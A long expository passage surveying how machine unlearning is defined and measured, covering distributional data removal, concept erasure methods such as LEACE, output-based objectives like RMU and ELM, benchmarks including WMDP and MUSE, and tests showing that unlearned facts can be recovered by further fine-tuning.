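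Circuit breaking and filtering also differ in how they affect a model's ability to use papers in its prompt. A model retrained without the dangerous papers can still understand one when a user provides it. If an unlearned model cannot, it has moved away from the retrained reference, although a developer who wants to prevent misuse would count this as an improvement. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that such developers also need to check what users ask and what the model answers, because changing the training data can't control what users put in a prompt.

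Suppose the company with the image generator decides exactly which training data counts as Spiderman and retrains without any of it. A user then asks for a slim man in a tight red and blue suit, with a black web pattern and large white eyes, swinging between skyscrapers on a rope. The model has learned about suits, webs and skyscrapers from other pictures, so it may well draw someone easily recognisable as Spiderman. The company has met a request to remove Spiderman's influence from the training data, but if the request was to make the generator unable to draw him, it needs a model that behaves differently from one that has never seen him.

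## Targets defined by distance between distributions or by erased representations

Two kinds of target offer mathematical guarantees without a retrained model or a full concept set. One requires the training data to become statistically unlike the unwanted material, and the other requires the model's internal representations to contain no usable information about the concept.

### Moving the data away from the unwanted material

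*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) treats a topic as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible text or image. Unwanted material, such as pictures of Spiderman, has distribution p₁, and material to keep has distribution p₂. The developer edits the training data so that it follows a new distribution, p.

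They compare distributions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] dx

This is the average, over samples from q, of how much more probable q makes them than p does, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The edited distribution satisfies (α, ε)-distributional unlearning if

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

The first condition requires p to describe the unwanted material poorly, and the second requires it to describe the wanted material well. The ε here is unrelated to the one in (ε, δ)-unlearning.

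To see how the two conditions interact, suppose each data point is a single number. The unwanted data follows a bell curve with mean 0 and the wanted data follows one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, so if the edited data follows such a curve with mean μ, then KL(p₁ ‖ p) = μ²/2 and KL(p₂ ‖ p) = (μ − 2)²/2.

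| Mean of the edited data | Divergence from unwanted data | Divergence from wanted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2.45 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 0.50 |

A training set with equal amounts of both kinds of data starts in the first row. Deleting all the unwanted data leads to the third row. Beyond that, the developer can get further from the unwanted data only by also moving away from the wanted data. Allouah and colleagues prove that for bell curves of the same shape the best achievable combinations satisfy

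ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)

A developer who could accept a divergence of 0.1 from the wanted data could therefore aim for α = 3. The 2025 text extends this result to a wider class of distributions. The abstract of the final version of *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, published at ICLR in 2026, mentions only Gaussians (bell curves).

The first two rows are worse than the third on both measures, so in this example deleting only part of the unwanted data never gives a better result than deleting all of it. The advantage of deleting less is that many unlearning methods need less computation when the forget set is smaller.

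### Choosing which samples to delete

If a developer is going to delete only some of the unwanted samples, Allouah and colleagues propose a selective method that deletes those furthest from the average of the wanted samples. Suppose the unwanted samples are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and there are four wanted samples with an average of 2. The mean of all eight is 1. Deleting one unwanted sample at random raises the mean to 1.14 on average, but the selective method deletes −2 and raises it to 1.43, closer to the wanted average of 2.

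They prove guarantees for both methods on one-dimensional bell curves. Suppose the developer deletes f of n₁ unwanted samples at random and keeps n₂ wanted ones. With high probability,

KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ 3 · ((n₁ − f)/n₂)² · KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) + sampling error

where the sampling error shrinks as n₂ grows. Halving the number of unwanted samples that remain therefore cuts the main term to a quarter. With selective deletion from two distributions that are close together, it cuts the corresponding term to about a sixteenth, because the remaining samples are also the ones most like the wanted data.

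The experiments measured how much of the unwanted data each method had to delete to halve a measure of how much the model had learned from it:

| Unwanted data | Measure | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, means 0.5 apart | Divergence still to gain | 65% | 18% |
| Bell curve, means 5 apart | Divergence still to gain | 65% | 50% |
| Comments with profanities | Share recognised as toxic | 100% | 85% |
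| Spam text messages | Share recognised as spam | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | Share recognised as cats | 80% | 50% |

Selective deletion thus removed 15 to 50 per cent less data than deleting everything on real data, and up to 82 per cent less on artificial data that matched the theory. Halving the score is also a modest goal, since a model that still recognises half as many cats has not forgotten the concept. To get accuracy on cats down to 20 per cent, the researchers had to delete 60 per cent of the photographs when they retrained from scratch, and 88 per cent when they only fine-tuned the existing model.

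Deleting all the profane comments sharply reduced the model's performance on toxic comments without profanities, which the profane ones had also helped it to recognise. Unlike in the bell-curve example, a developer might therefore prefer partial deletion both because it gives better results and because it removes less data.

### What the distance leaves out

This target replaces the retrained model with two numerical limits, but the developer still needs samples of the unwanted and wanted material. Allouah and colleagues assume that a keyword search, a classifier or human reviewers have already found them. For the comments, a list of profanities selected 8.6 per cent of the collection. For Spiderman, someone would still have to decide whether Halloween photographs belonged to p₁ or p₂. The same decision made the full concept set hard to define.

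The distance must also reflect the concept being forgotten. For text, the researchers compared weighted word counts, so two sentences with the same meaning but different words could be far apart. For images, they compared features calculated by a neural network. The simplest selective method deletes the pictures least like the ones to be kept, so it might delete comic panels first and leave photographs of children in Spiderman costumes. A generator could still learn what Spiderman looks like from those photographs.

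KL divergence can be misleading for data made up of separate documents. Suppose p₁ gives equal probability to 1,000 documents about the bridge, and p gives equal probability to 999 of them and none to the last. That one missing document makes KL(p₁ ‖ p) infinite, so p meets the removal condition for any α, even though a model trained on p would still learn the year from the other 999. This cannot happen in the Gaussian analysis, because a Gaussian gives every value positive density. A developer working with text would need another way to rule it out.

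Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, avoid this problem by defining the target by how well someone could tell which distribution a sample came from, taking both kinds of error into account. Telling p from p₁ must be easier than a chosen standard of comparison, and telling p from p₂ must be harder than another. If the edited data in the earlier example has mean 2.45, the best test can tell it from the unwanted data 89 per cent of the time and from the wanted data 59 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The best test for the 999 bridge documents would score only 50.05 per cent, so that edit would fail any serious standard. Like Allouah and colleagues, however, Pandey and Kulkarni assume that an earlier process has supplied the samples.

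The guarantee about what a model learns is weaker than the condition on the data. Allouah and colleagues prove that if a classifier is trained perfectly on p, its average error on the unwanted data exceeds the lowest possible error by at least α − δ₁, where δ₁ is the divergence between the inputs, ignoring their labels. Suppose the unwanted data consists of cartoon cats labelled "cat" and the wanted data includes photographs of cats with the same label. If the two collections differ only in how the pictures look, δ₁ accounts for the whole divergence, so the result doesn't guarantee any extra error and the classifier may still recognise cartoon cats.

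*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) applies a distributional target to an image generator's output. The target makes images of the concept less likely but keeps the relative probabilities of all other images the same, so a generator that drew twice as many portraits as landscapes still does. The edited generator is compared with the original, so there is no need to retrain one, but someone still has to decide which images show the concept.

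### Hiding a concept from linear predictors

Concept erasure changes a model's internal calculations instead of its training data. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a representation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Suppose a researcher labels texts by whether they are about Spiderman. Concept erasure edits the texts' representations so that nobody can predict the label from them.

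Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solve this problem exactly for linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. A representation X linearly guards a label C if no linear predictor has a lower average penalty for errors than always giving the same answer. This must hold for every convex penalty, including the standard ones for training classifiers.

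Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every group has the same average representation:

E[X | C = c] = E[X] for every value c

A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. If the groups have the same average representation, the predictor therefore gives them the same average output. With a convex loss, variation around that output cannot lower the expected loss, so always predicting the average output does at least as well.

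To make the averages equal, LEACE replaces each representation x with

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. P then keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the part of the representation that correlates with the label. For a label with two values, that part spans at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Belrose and colleagues prove that, among all edits that remove this correlation by multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a constant, this one changes the representations least in average squared distance.

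Their two-dimensional example has four equally likely points. The labels here are added for illustration:

| Label | Original | Second number set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiderman | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Other | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Spiderman | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Other | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The Spiderman points average (0, 1) and the others average (0, −1), so the second number helps to predict the label. Setting it to zero makes the two groups identical, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead keeps the part of the second number that can be predicted from the first, which is unrelated to the label. This also makes the groups identical, but with an average squared change of only 1.

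To test this on real text, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained that classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Hiding gender overall had not stopped even a linear classifier from treating men and women in the same profession differently.

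Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. They had to calculate the edits one layer at a time because editing one layer changes what the later ones receive. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model relied on the information that LEACE removed. However, nearly every sentence involves parts of speech, and Belrose and colleagues say that much narrower concepts still need testing.

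### What other predictors can recover

Linear guarding can leave a concept recoverable by a nonlinear classifier. Suppose instead that the Spiderman texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every Spiderman text and −1 for every other text.

A neural network's layers can combine numbers in this non-linear way, so a concept hidden from linear predictors at one layer may be easy to read at the next. Applying LEACE to every layer removes the linear trace each time it reappears, but a layer can still use the concept before the next edit. Belrose and colleagues suggest applying these edits during training, but note that a model might then learn to encode the concept in completely non-linear ways.

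Some linear rules can escape the guarantee. Suppose a linear predictor gives three of every four Spiderman texts a score of −1 and the fourth a score of 3, and gives every other text a score of 0. Both groups average 0, but if they are the same size, a cutoff between −1 and 0 labels seven texts in eight correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because a count of errors is not a convex penalty. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about ranking, which is that groups with equal averages can still tend to rank differently. In the example above, a randomly chosen other text outranks a randomly chosen Spiderman text three times in four.

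Researchers have also tried to defend against non-linear predictors, which *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes as largely an open problem. One approach calculates many non-linear features of the representation and applies linear erasure to them. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that this blocks predictors that are linear in the chosen features but not those that combine the features in other ways. They show that suitable classifiers can still partly recover the attribute after several earlier erasure methods, including some that fine-tune the whole language model.

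Obliviator trains a series of small networks to reduce a general measure of dependence between the representation and the attribute. It also trains each network to preserve information useful for the task. In the biographies, this made the representations of men and women in the same profession overlap, while different professions remained separate. Stronger erasure still makes representations somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller for those from more capable language models.

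How much erasure a study reports therefore depends on which predictor the researchers use to check it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares methods at the same level of linear leakage but also tests them with a small neural network. It warns that the linear comparison does not guarantee complete removal.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to prevent every non-linear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Nobody without the key could find it in practice, so no training procedure could learn to remove it selectively. Ordinary language models presumably don't encrypt their concepts, so this worst case explains why a general guarantee is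 hard to obtain but provides little evidence about how well erasure works on a typical model.

### Requiring zero information

Mutual information, I(X; C), provides a target that doesn't depend on the type of predictor. It measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about C, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In that case, no predictor can predict C better from X than from the label frequencies alone.

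In the example where multiplying the two numbers reveals the label, I(X; C) is 1 bit, although linear predictors learn nothing. Deleting the second number reduces I(X; C) to zero, because the first is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both groups. But the deletion also halves the information in the representation, from 2 bits to 1. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines the general goal as an edited representation that has almost no mutual information with the concept and as much as possible with the original representation.

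Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, build this trade-off into the target. In simplified form, they look for an output R that minimises

(1 − λ) · (loss of useful information) + λ · I(R; C)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight erasure gets. R can be edited data, a representation or a model's final answer. Their example is a recruiting model that favoured men even after its developers had removed explicit mentions of gender, because it could still use clues such as the name of an all-women college. A penalty on mutual information counts such clues too.

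For some measures of usefulness, Xu and Strohmer also derive the best output that is completely independent of the attribute. It moves each group's distribution to a kind of average of all the groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have the values 1, 2 and 3, and 5, 6 and 7. Matching the values by rank and averaging them gives both groups 3, 4 and 5, which hides the group but preserves the order within it. Unlike LEACE, this edit requires the group label of each new item, so a developer removing Spiderman would first have to determine whether each input involves him.

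Xu and Strohmer define a separate target for deleting listed records, which an auditor can check from the released model and the original dataset without retraining. This would help the Biobank researcher show that a deletion had worked, but it cannot be used for a concept that has no list of records.

Achieving independence in practice is harder than defining it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that its method protects perfectly against non-linear predictors if it makes the representation exactly independent of the concept and can still reconstruct the original perfectly when given the concept. Training uses a finite sample and may not meet those conditions. The method did well in tests with non-linear predictors, but these results are weaker evidence of protection than the proof would be if its conditions held.

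Facts also pose a more basic problem, because a fact is the same in every text. The bridge opened in 1932, so the label "1932" is a constant, and its mutual information with any representation is zero before any editing. LEACE's condition is also already met, since a single group always has the same average as the whole. A developer would have to choose a label that varies, such as whether a text is about the bridge or whether it gives a year of opening. Removing that label might make the fact harder for the model to use, but the proofs don't establish that the model will be unable to give the year.

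### Paraphrases, deductions and prompts

Both kinds of erasure replace the retrained model with a condition on representations or outputs, and whoever labels the examples defines the concept. Erasure can handle paraphrases better than a search for matching words, because representations often reflect meaning. The edit accounts for the wording "Drivers first crossed the river here in 1932" if the labelled texts include it, but if they are all plain English statements, the guarantee doesn't extend to an Arabic text or a riddle. Distributional unlearning depends on its samples in the same way, and its measure of distance can add another gap.

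Deduction defeats distributional unlearning more directly. Suppose p₁ contains texts that name Camila's child, while p₂ contains texts about her marriage and about Wyatt's father. The developer must keep the edited data close to p₂, so the target preserves the two facts from which anyone can work out the third. For City 50337, the developer would have no samples stating the city's name to put in p₁. Erasing a label for texts that name Camila's child would likewise leave the model able to represent her husband and his son. Full independence from the label might remove some of this supporting information if it occurred mostly in the labelled texts, but only because of that correlation, since the method cannot identify premises.

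Distributional unlearning changes only the training data, so a user can still describe Spiderman in a prompt, as with a retrained model. Erasure has an advantage if the developer applies it whenever the model runs, because it then also changes the prompt's representation. But the guarantee holds on average over texts like those the researcher labelled, and a description that doesn't name Spiderman may produce a representation unlike any of theirs. If the developer has released the model with the edit as a separate step, anyone who downloads it can also skip that step.

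## Targets defined by what the model says and how easily it relearns

Most attempts to remove knowledge from language models aim only to stop the model from giving certain answers. Qiu and colleagues explain that the traditional goal was to match the retrained model, but retraining a large language model is generally infeasible, and outside auditors can't see a company's training data. Researchers therefore restated the goal as removing the content of the forget set from the model while keeping everything else.

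The restated goal needs no retrained model, but it can contradict itself. In the DUSK benchmark, 60 professors appeared in both the document to be deleted and the others, so no model could lose everything in that document and keep everything in the rest. Retraining without the document resolves the conflict, because the model still learns the shared facts from the others. Without a retrained model as a reference, the developer has to decide whether to keep those facts.

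### What each method counts as success

*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sorts these methods by purpose and gives a typical objective for each, meaning a quantity to minimize in training. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the bridge opened in 1932. Let x be the question and y the answer, with tokens y₁ to y_T. The model gives each token a probability p(y_t | x, y_<t), given the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. E is the average over the forget set.

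The most direct approach makes the answer less likely. Gradient ascent minimises

E [ Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

If the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.98, the logarithm of that probability is −0.02. At 0.01 it is −4.6, and at one in a million it is −13.8. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the probability even after it reaches the level of a lucky guess. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of the models retrained without the bridge documents still gave the right year, but nothing in this objective makes training stop at that rate.

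Editing replaces the answer with another, ȳ, such as "1950":

E [ −Σ_t log p(ȳ_t | x, ȳ_<t) ] + λ · E′ [ Dist(f(x′), f₀(x′)) ]

The first term makes "1950" more likely. The second penalises any difference between the new model f and the original f₀ on questions x′ whose answers should stay the same, where E′ is the average over those questions and λ sets their weight. The developer has to choose both the false year and the protected questions, and nothing in retraining from scratch would lead a model to favour 1950.

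Refusal methods use a similar objective with a stock reply, ỹ, such as "I don't know":

E [ −Σ_t log p(ỹ_t | x, ỹ_<t) ]

They count a refusal as success, although a retrained model might well guess.

Other methods try to make the model confused. One objective compares its predictions with U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

E [ (1/T) Σ_t KL(p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ U) ]

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a perfect score would make "1932" and "banana" equally likely, but someone who had never heard of the bridge would still answer with a year.

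A model can also become confused if training disrupts its internal activity. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by pushing the model's representations of unwanted text towards a random direction. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its objective as

E [ Σ_t ‖M(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E′ [ Σ_t ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² ]

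M(t) is the model's representation of token t, u is the random direction, and c sets how far to push. The second part covers text the model should still understand and keeps its representations close to the original ones, M₀(t). α balances the two parts, and Atil and colleagues found that its best value varied widely between models and datasets.

Atil and colleagues also found that one objective doesn't suit every purpose. An approach like RMU reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3 per cent, while one that targeted signs of toxicity in several layers reduced it by 6 to 24 per cent. They therefore regard unlearning as a family of problems that calls for different methods, much as developers use different kinds of training to make a model follow instructions or adopt a style.

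Finally, some methods leave the parameters unchanged and alter the input or output when a question seems to concern the forgotten topic. Their success depends on how well the system recognises such questions.

### Imitating a model that never knew

Some methods instead aim for the answer a model would give if it had never learned the concept. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to approximate the predictions of a model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions from two others, the original and a copy with extra training on the books. The copy tended to steer text towards Harry Potter even when the prompt hardly mentioned him.

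Consider the unfinished sentence "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw". Both models favour "Ron" and "Hermione" as the next word, but the copy scores them even higher. If extra training on the books raises a word's score, the word is probably specific to them. Eldan and Russinovich therefore subtract a multiple of the increase:

v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_copy − v_original)

Here v is the score a model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities. A word that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The α in this formula, which is unrelated to the one in RMU, sets how strongly to correct. With made-up scores and α = 2, the calculation gives:

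| Next word | Original model | Copy with extra training | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Hermione | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| his | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The original model gives "Ron" about seven times the probability of "his". The generic scores reverse this. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the score for "his" from rising to 6 merely because the copy had become less likely to produce ordinary words.

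This formula alone did not always produce generic predictions. For example, if the original model already gives "Ron" such a high score that extra training doesn't raise it, the formula changes nothing. So Eldan and Russinovich also used their dictionary of substitutes to rewrite the text. They recorded the model's predictions for the rewritten text and used them to construct new training targets for the original text.

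The result depends on how long the copy trains, the value of α and the contents of the dictionary, none of which is involved in retraining a model without the books. Eldan and Russinovich adjusted these settings until the output seemed generic enough, so the method already relies on their idea of what ignorance of Harry Potter looks like.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, get their substitute for ignorance from the model itself. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), compares what the model predicts after an introduction presenting the writer as a novice in the subject with what it predicts after one presenting the writer as an expert. For each possible next word w, the target is

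p_target(w) ∝ p(w) · [ p(w | novice) / p(w | expert) ]^η

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The fraction lowers the probability of words that an expert would be more likely to use, and η sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose a story says that the pupils went outside to play, and only two next words are possible:

| Next word | No introduction | Novice | Expert | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 |
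|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quidditch | 80% | 40% | 90% | 23% | 2% |
| football | 20% | 60% | 10% | 77% | 98% |

In this example, the target makes "Quidditch" less likely than it is when the model writes as a novice, so the developer decides how ignorant the model should be by choosing η. The target also depends on how well the model can imitate a novice. Gandikota and colleagues found that larger models did not need a separate training objective to keep their writing fluent, and suggest that these models can classify text more precisely. If so, two models could have different targets for the same request just because one classifies text on the subject more precisely.

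The earlier experiment with the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach used another substitute, the average of the model's predictions when other people's names replaced his. This average represents ignorance of one person, whereas the novice in ELM is ignorant of a whole subject. Neither matches a model trained on a particular retain set, except by chance.

ELM does well on the criteria it was designed to meet. Gandikota and colleagues trained it on 5,000 short texts about biology and 1,000 about cybersecurity, then tested it on WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous knowledge. They also had each model write about the forgotten subjects and used another language model to measure how unpredictable the text was. High numbers usually indicate gibberish. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the first three tests.

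| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

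On Zephyr, ELM and RMU reduced the scores about equally, but the ELM model's text was much more predictable. On Llama, ELM removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more general knowledge, but its text was less predictable than RMU's. Predictable text isn't always good, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. ELM also lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's biology score from 82.4 to 33.7 per cent.

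### Scores with and without a retrained model

WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so Gandikota and colleagues count a score near 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, as success. But a model that lacks the knowledge could still score higher. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data beat guessing when shown the options, perhaps partly because they are good at multiple-choice tests. A method that pushes the score down to 25 per cent may therefore be removing that skill as well as knowledge of biology.

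RWKU, the benchmark about 200 famous people, has no retrained model for comparison either. It tests whether facts reappear when the model is given direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts. Yoon and colleagues regard this as a test of how reliably a method suppresses knowledge. The test is useful to someone who wants the model to stop talking about Stephen King, but passing it is not evidence that the model's knowledge of him has been deleted.

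MUSE has a retrained model but uses it for only some of its scores. To check for privacy leaks, it measures how well someone can tell whether particular texts were in the training data, and compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. To check whether the model can recite the texts or answer questions about them, it measures word overlap and treats a lower score as better. By that rule, gradient ascent scored better than the retrained model on forgetting the Harry Potter books.

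Yoon and colleagues think such scores have shaped the methods. If a benchmark gives higher scores to models that don't reproduce an answer, researchers will develop methods that block answers, and scores will improve whether or not the models become more like retrained ones. They object only to treating the scores as evidence of deletion without a reference model.

### What ignorance looks like

Cho and colleagues show how far a blocked answer can be from an ignorant one. The measure they prefer to TOFU's forget quality, called FADE, adds the KL divergences in both directions between the answers of the retrained and unlearned models:

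FADE = KL(p_retrained ‖ p_unlearned) + KL(p_unlearned ‖ p_retrained)

They estimated it by sampling 100 answers to each question from each model. They also compared retrained models with one another to see how much difference to expect from chance.

One question asks what the father of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa does for a living. Three models never trained on this author made similar guesses. They gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15, 41 and 18 per cent, and their other guesses included photographers, dancers and accountants. Of the five unlearning methods tested, the one that came closest to these probabilities gave the dermatologist about one in 900 million.

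The unlearned models failed in their own ways. One repeated the word "narratives", another rambled about hairdressers, and a third sometimes replied "My understanding doesn't cover that subject." No method produced a model nearly as close to the retrained models as they were to each other, and with two of the methods FADE rose as unlearning went on.

The results for images were similar. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on pictures in 50 artistic styles, and trained reference models without the Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh pictures. Asked for a Van Gogh, the reference models painted in a different but consistent style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. The usual test asks only whether a classifier fails to recognise the result as a Van Gogh:

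| Model | Not recognised as Van Gogh | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 108.2 |
| Second retrained model | 99% | 1.9 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |

All four unlearning methods (the last four rows) left the generator further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning. ESD and EDiff did so by producing pictures without any particular style. Cho and colleagues point out that this can reveal what the developer removed, since a generator that loses all style only when asked for Van Gogh has evidently been altered to avoid his style.

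There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these numbers. KL divergence becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer to which the other model gives a high probability, so a model that always refuses can be extremely far from the reference while disclosing nothing. The image scores are also approximations. The reference models started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a great deal of art, so they are suitable references for deleting the benchmark's Van Gogh pictures but not for forgetting Van Gogh.

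### Testing on text outside the forget set

A score can also mislead because researchers calculate it only on the forget set. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then made it unlearn one of the novels. They chose a novel published after the model's original training data ended, so that the model had not already been trained on it. They then took sentences from that novel's fan fiction and ran a common test for whether a text was in the training data. The less a sentence resembled the novel in the model's representations, the more likely the test was to classify it as still remembered.

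Jia and colleagues consider this a failure because fan fiction uses the characters and events of the original. But the fan fiction was also in the training data, and they had not included it in the data to be unlearned. A model retrained without the novel would still have been trained on those stories. Whether the unlearned model should forget them depends on whether the request was to delete only the book or also everything derived from it. Jia and colleagues say explicitly that they mean to delete the derived material too.

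For a broader test, they generated 100 related sentences for each combination of model and forget set. Each sentence had to be fluent, become more likely when the model trained further on the forget set, and have a representation unlike those of the original sentences. Three models, two unlearning methods and three forget sets gave 18 unlearned models. For each one, they compared seven measures of forgetting on the original and generated sentences.

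In 77 of the 126 comparisons, or 61.1 per cent, the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The problem was worst for the novel:

| Forget set | Comparisons with a large difference |
|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 |
| Text about biological weapons | 22 of 42 |

The generated sentences appeared less thoroughly forgotten than the originals in 68 of the 77 cases and more thoroughly forgotten in the other nine. No measure was consistent in every setting.

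Jia and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult sentences, so these figures don't estimate how much related knowledge a typical model retains. The gap generally grew when they required the sentences to be less similar to the originals. They acknowledge that the unlearning methods may have failed on related text, in which case the measures correctly detected the failure once someone applied them to that text. They answer that a measure used for copyright or safety should report the worst result on related text, rather than only the result on the forget set.

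The link between the generated sentences and the novel is also uncertain. Further training on a book can make a sentence more likely because the model learns the book's style, even if the sentence contains none of the story. In a check by topic, 90 per cent of the generated sentences fell into groups made up mainly of sentences from the novel rather than the other books, but a separate analysis could not assign 63 per cent of them to any of the novel's topics. Someone would again need to define everything that belongs to the concept to say which sentences the model should have forgotten.

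### Teaching some facts to test others

A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the answer stored in its parameters. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests for this by training an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and then asking it about others. If those other facts were not in this retraining and can't be inferred from the facts that were, correct answers must come from information that was already in the parameters.

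They begin with an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but imagine that it had been founded in 1949. If unlearning has removed the date, the model's parameters should not differ predictably between the two cases. Let Y be the answer, θ the parameters before unlearning and U(θ) the parameters afterwards. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Deeb and Roger let the fact vary between possible worlds. This avoids the problem with concept erasure, where a fact such as the bridge's opening in 1932 was the same in every text and so had no mutual information with anything. But applying their definition to the bridge requires deciding what else would vary with the year. If the bridge had opened in 1933, its fiftieth anniversary would have been in 1983, so a model that kept the anniversary report would still contain information about the opening year. Deeb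 and Roger limit their definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess, and their test to facts that don't reveal one another.

The study used four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and randomly generated birthdays. It divided questions from each collection into five groups of 157, trained the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. It then compared the model's score with the original model's score after the same training. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score divided by the original's, so scores of 72 and 80 per cent would give a recovery rate of 90 per cent.

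The test covered RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text to keep. For facts that Llama 3 had learned during pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent when it lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. Even when RMU damaged the model so badly that accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, accuracy on the forgotten facts was still high after the further training.

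A recovery rate of 88 per cent doesn't quite mean that 88 per cent of the knowledge remained, because a model can guess. On a four-option test where the model originally scored 80 per cent, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of 31 per cent. An 88 per cent rate would mean a score of about 70 per cent, which is roughly 83 per cent of the original lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have remained.

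The birthdays provided a control because the researchers had made them up, so a model could learn them only by fine-tuning. When they trained a model on four groups without teaching it the fifth, its best score on the fifth was 31.2 per cent, not far above guessing. The further training therefore taught it little about the fifth group.

The birthdays were also easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35 per cent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, though they tested only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, TOFU's experiments with invented authors may make some methods look more thorough than they would be on real knowledge.

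A high recovery rate is strong evidence that information remained, but a low rate doesn't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back others. Deeb and Roger made one model that hid certain birthdays but still gave others, and further training raised accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 per cent. They note that more natural cases might behave differently.

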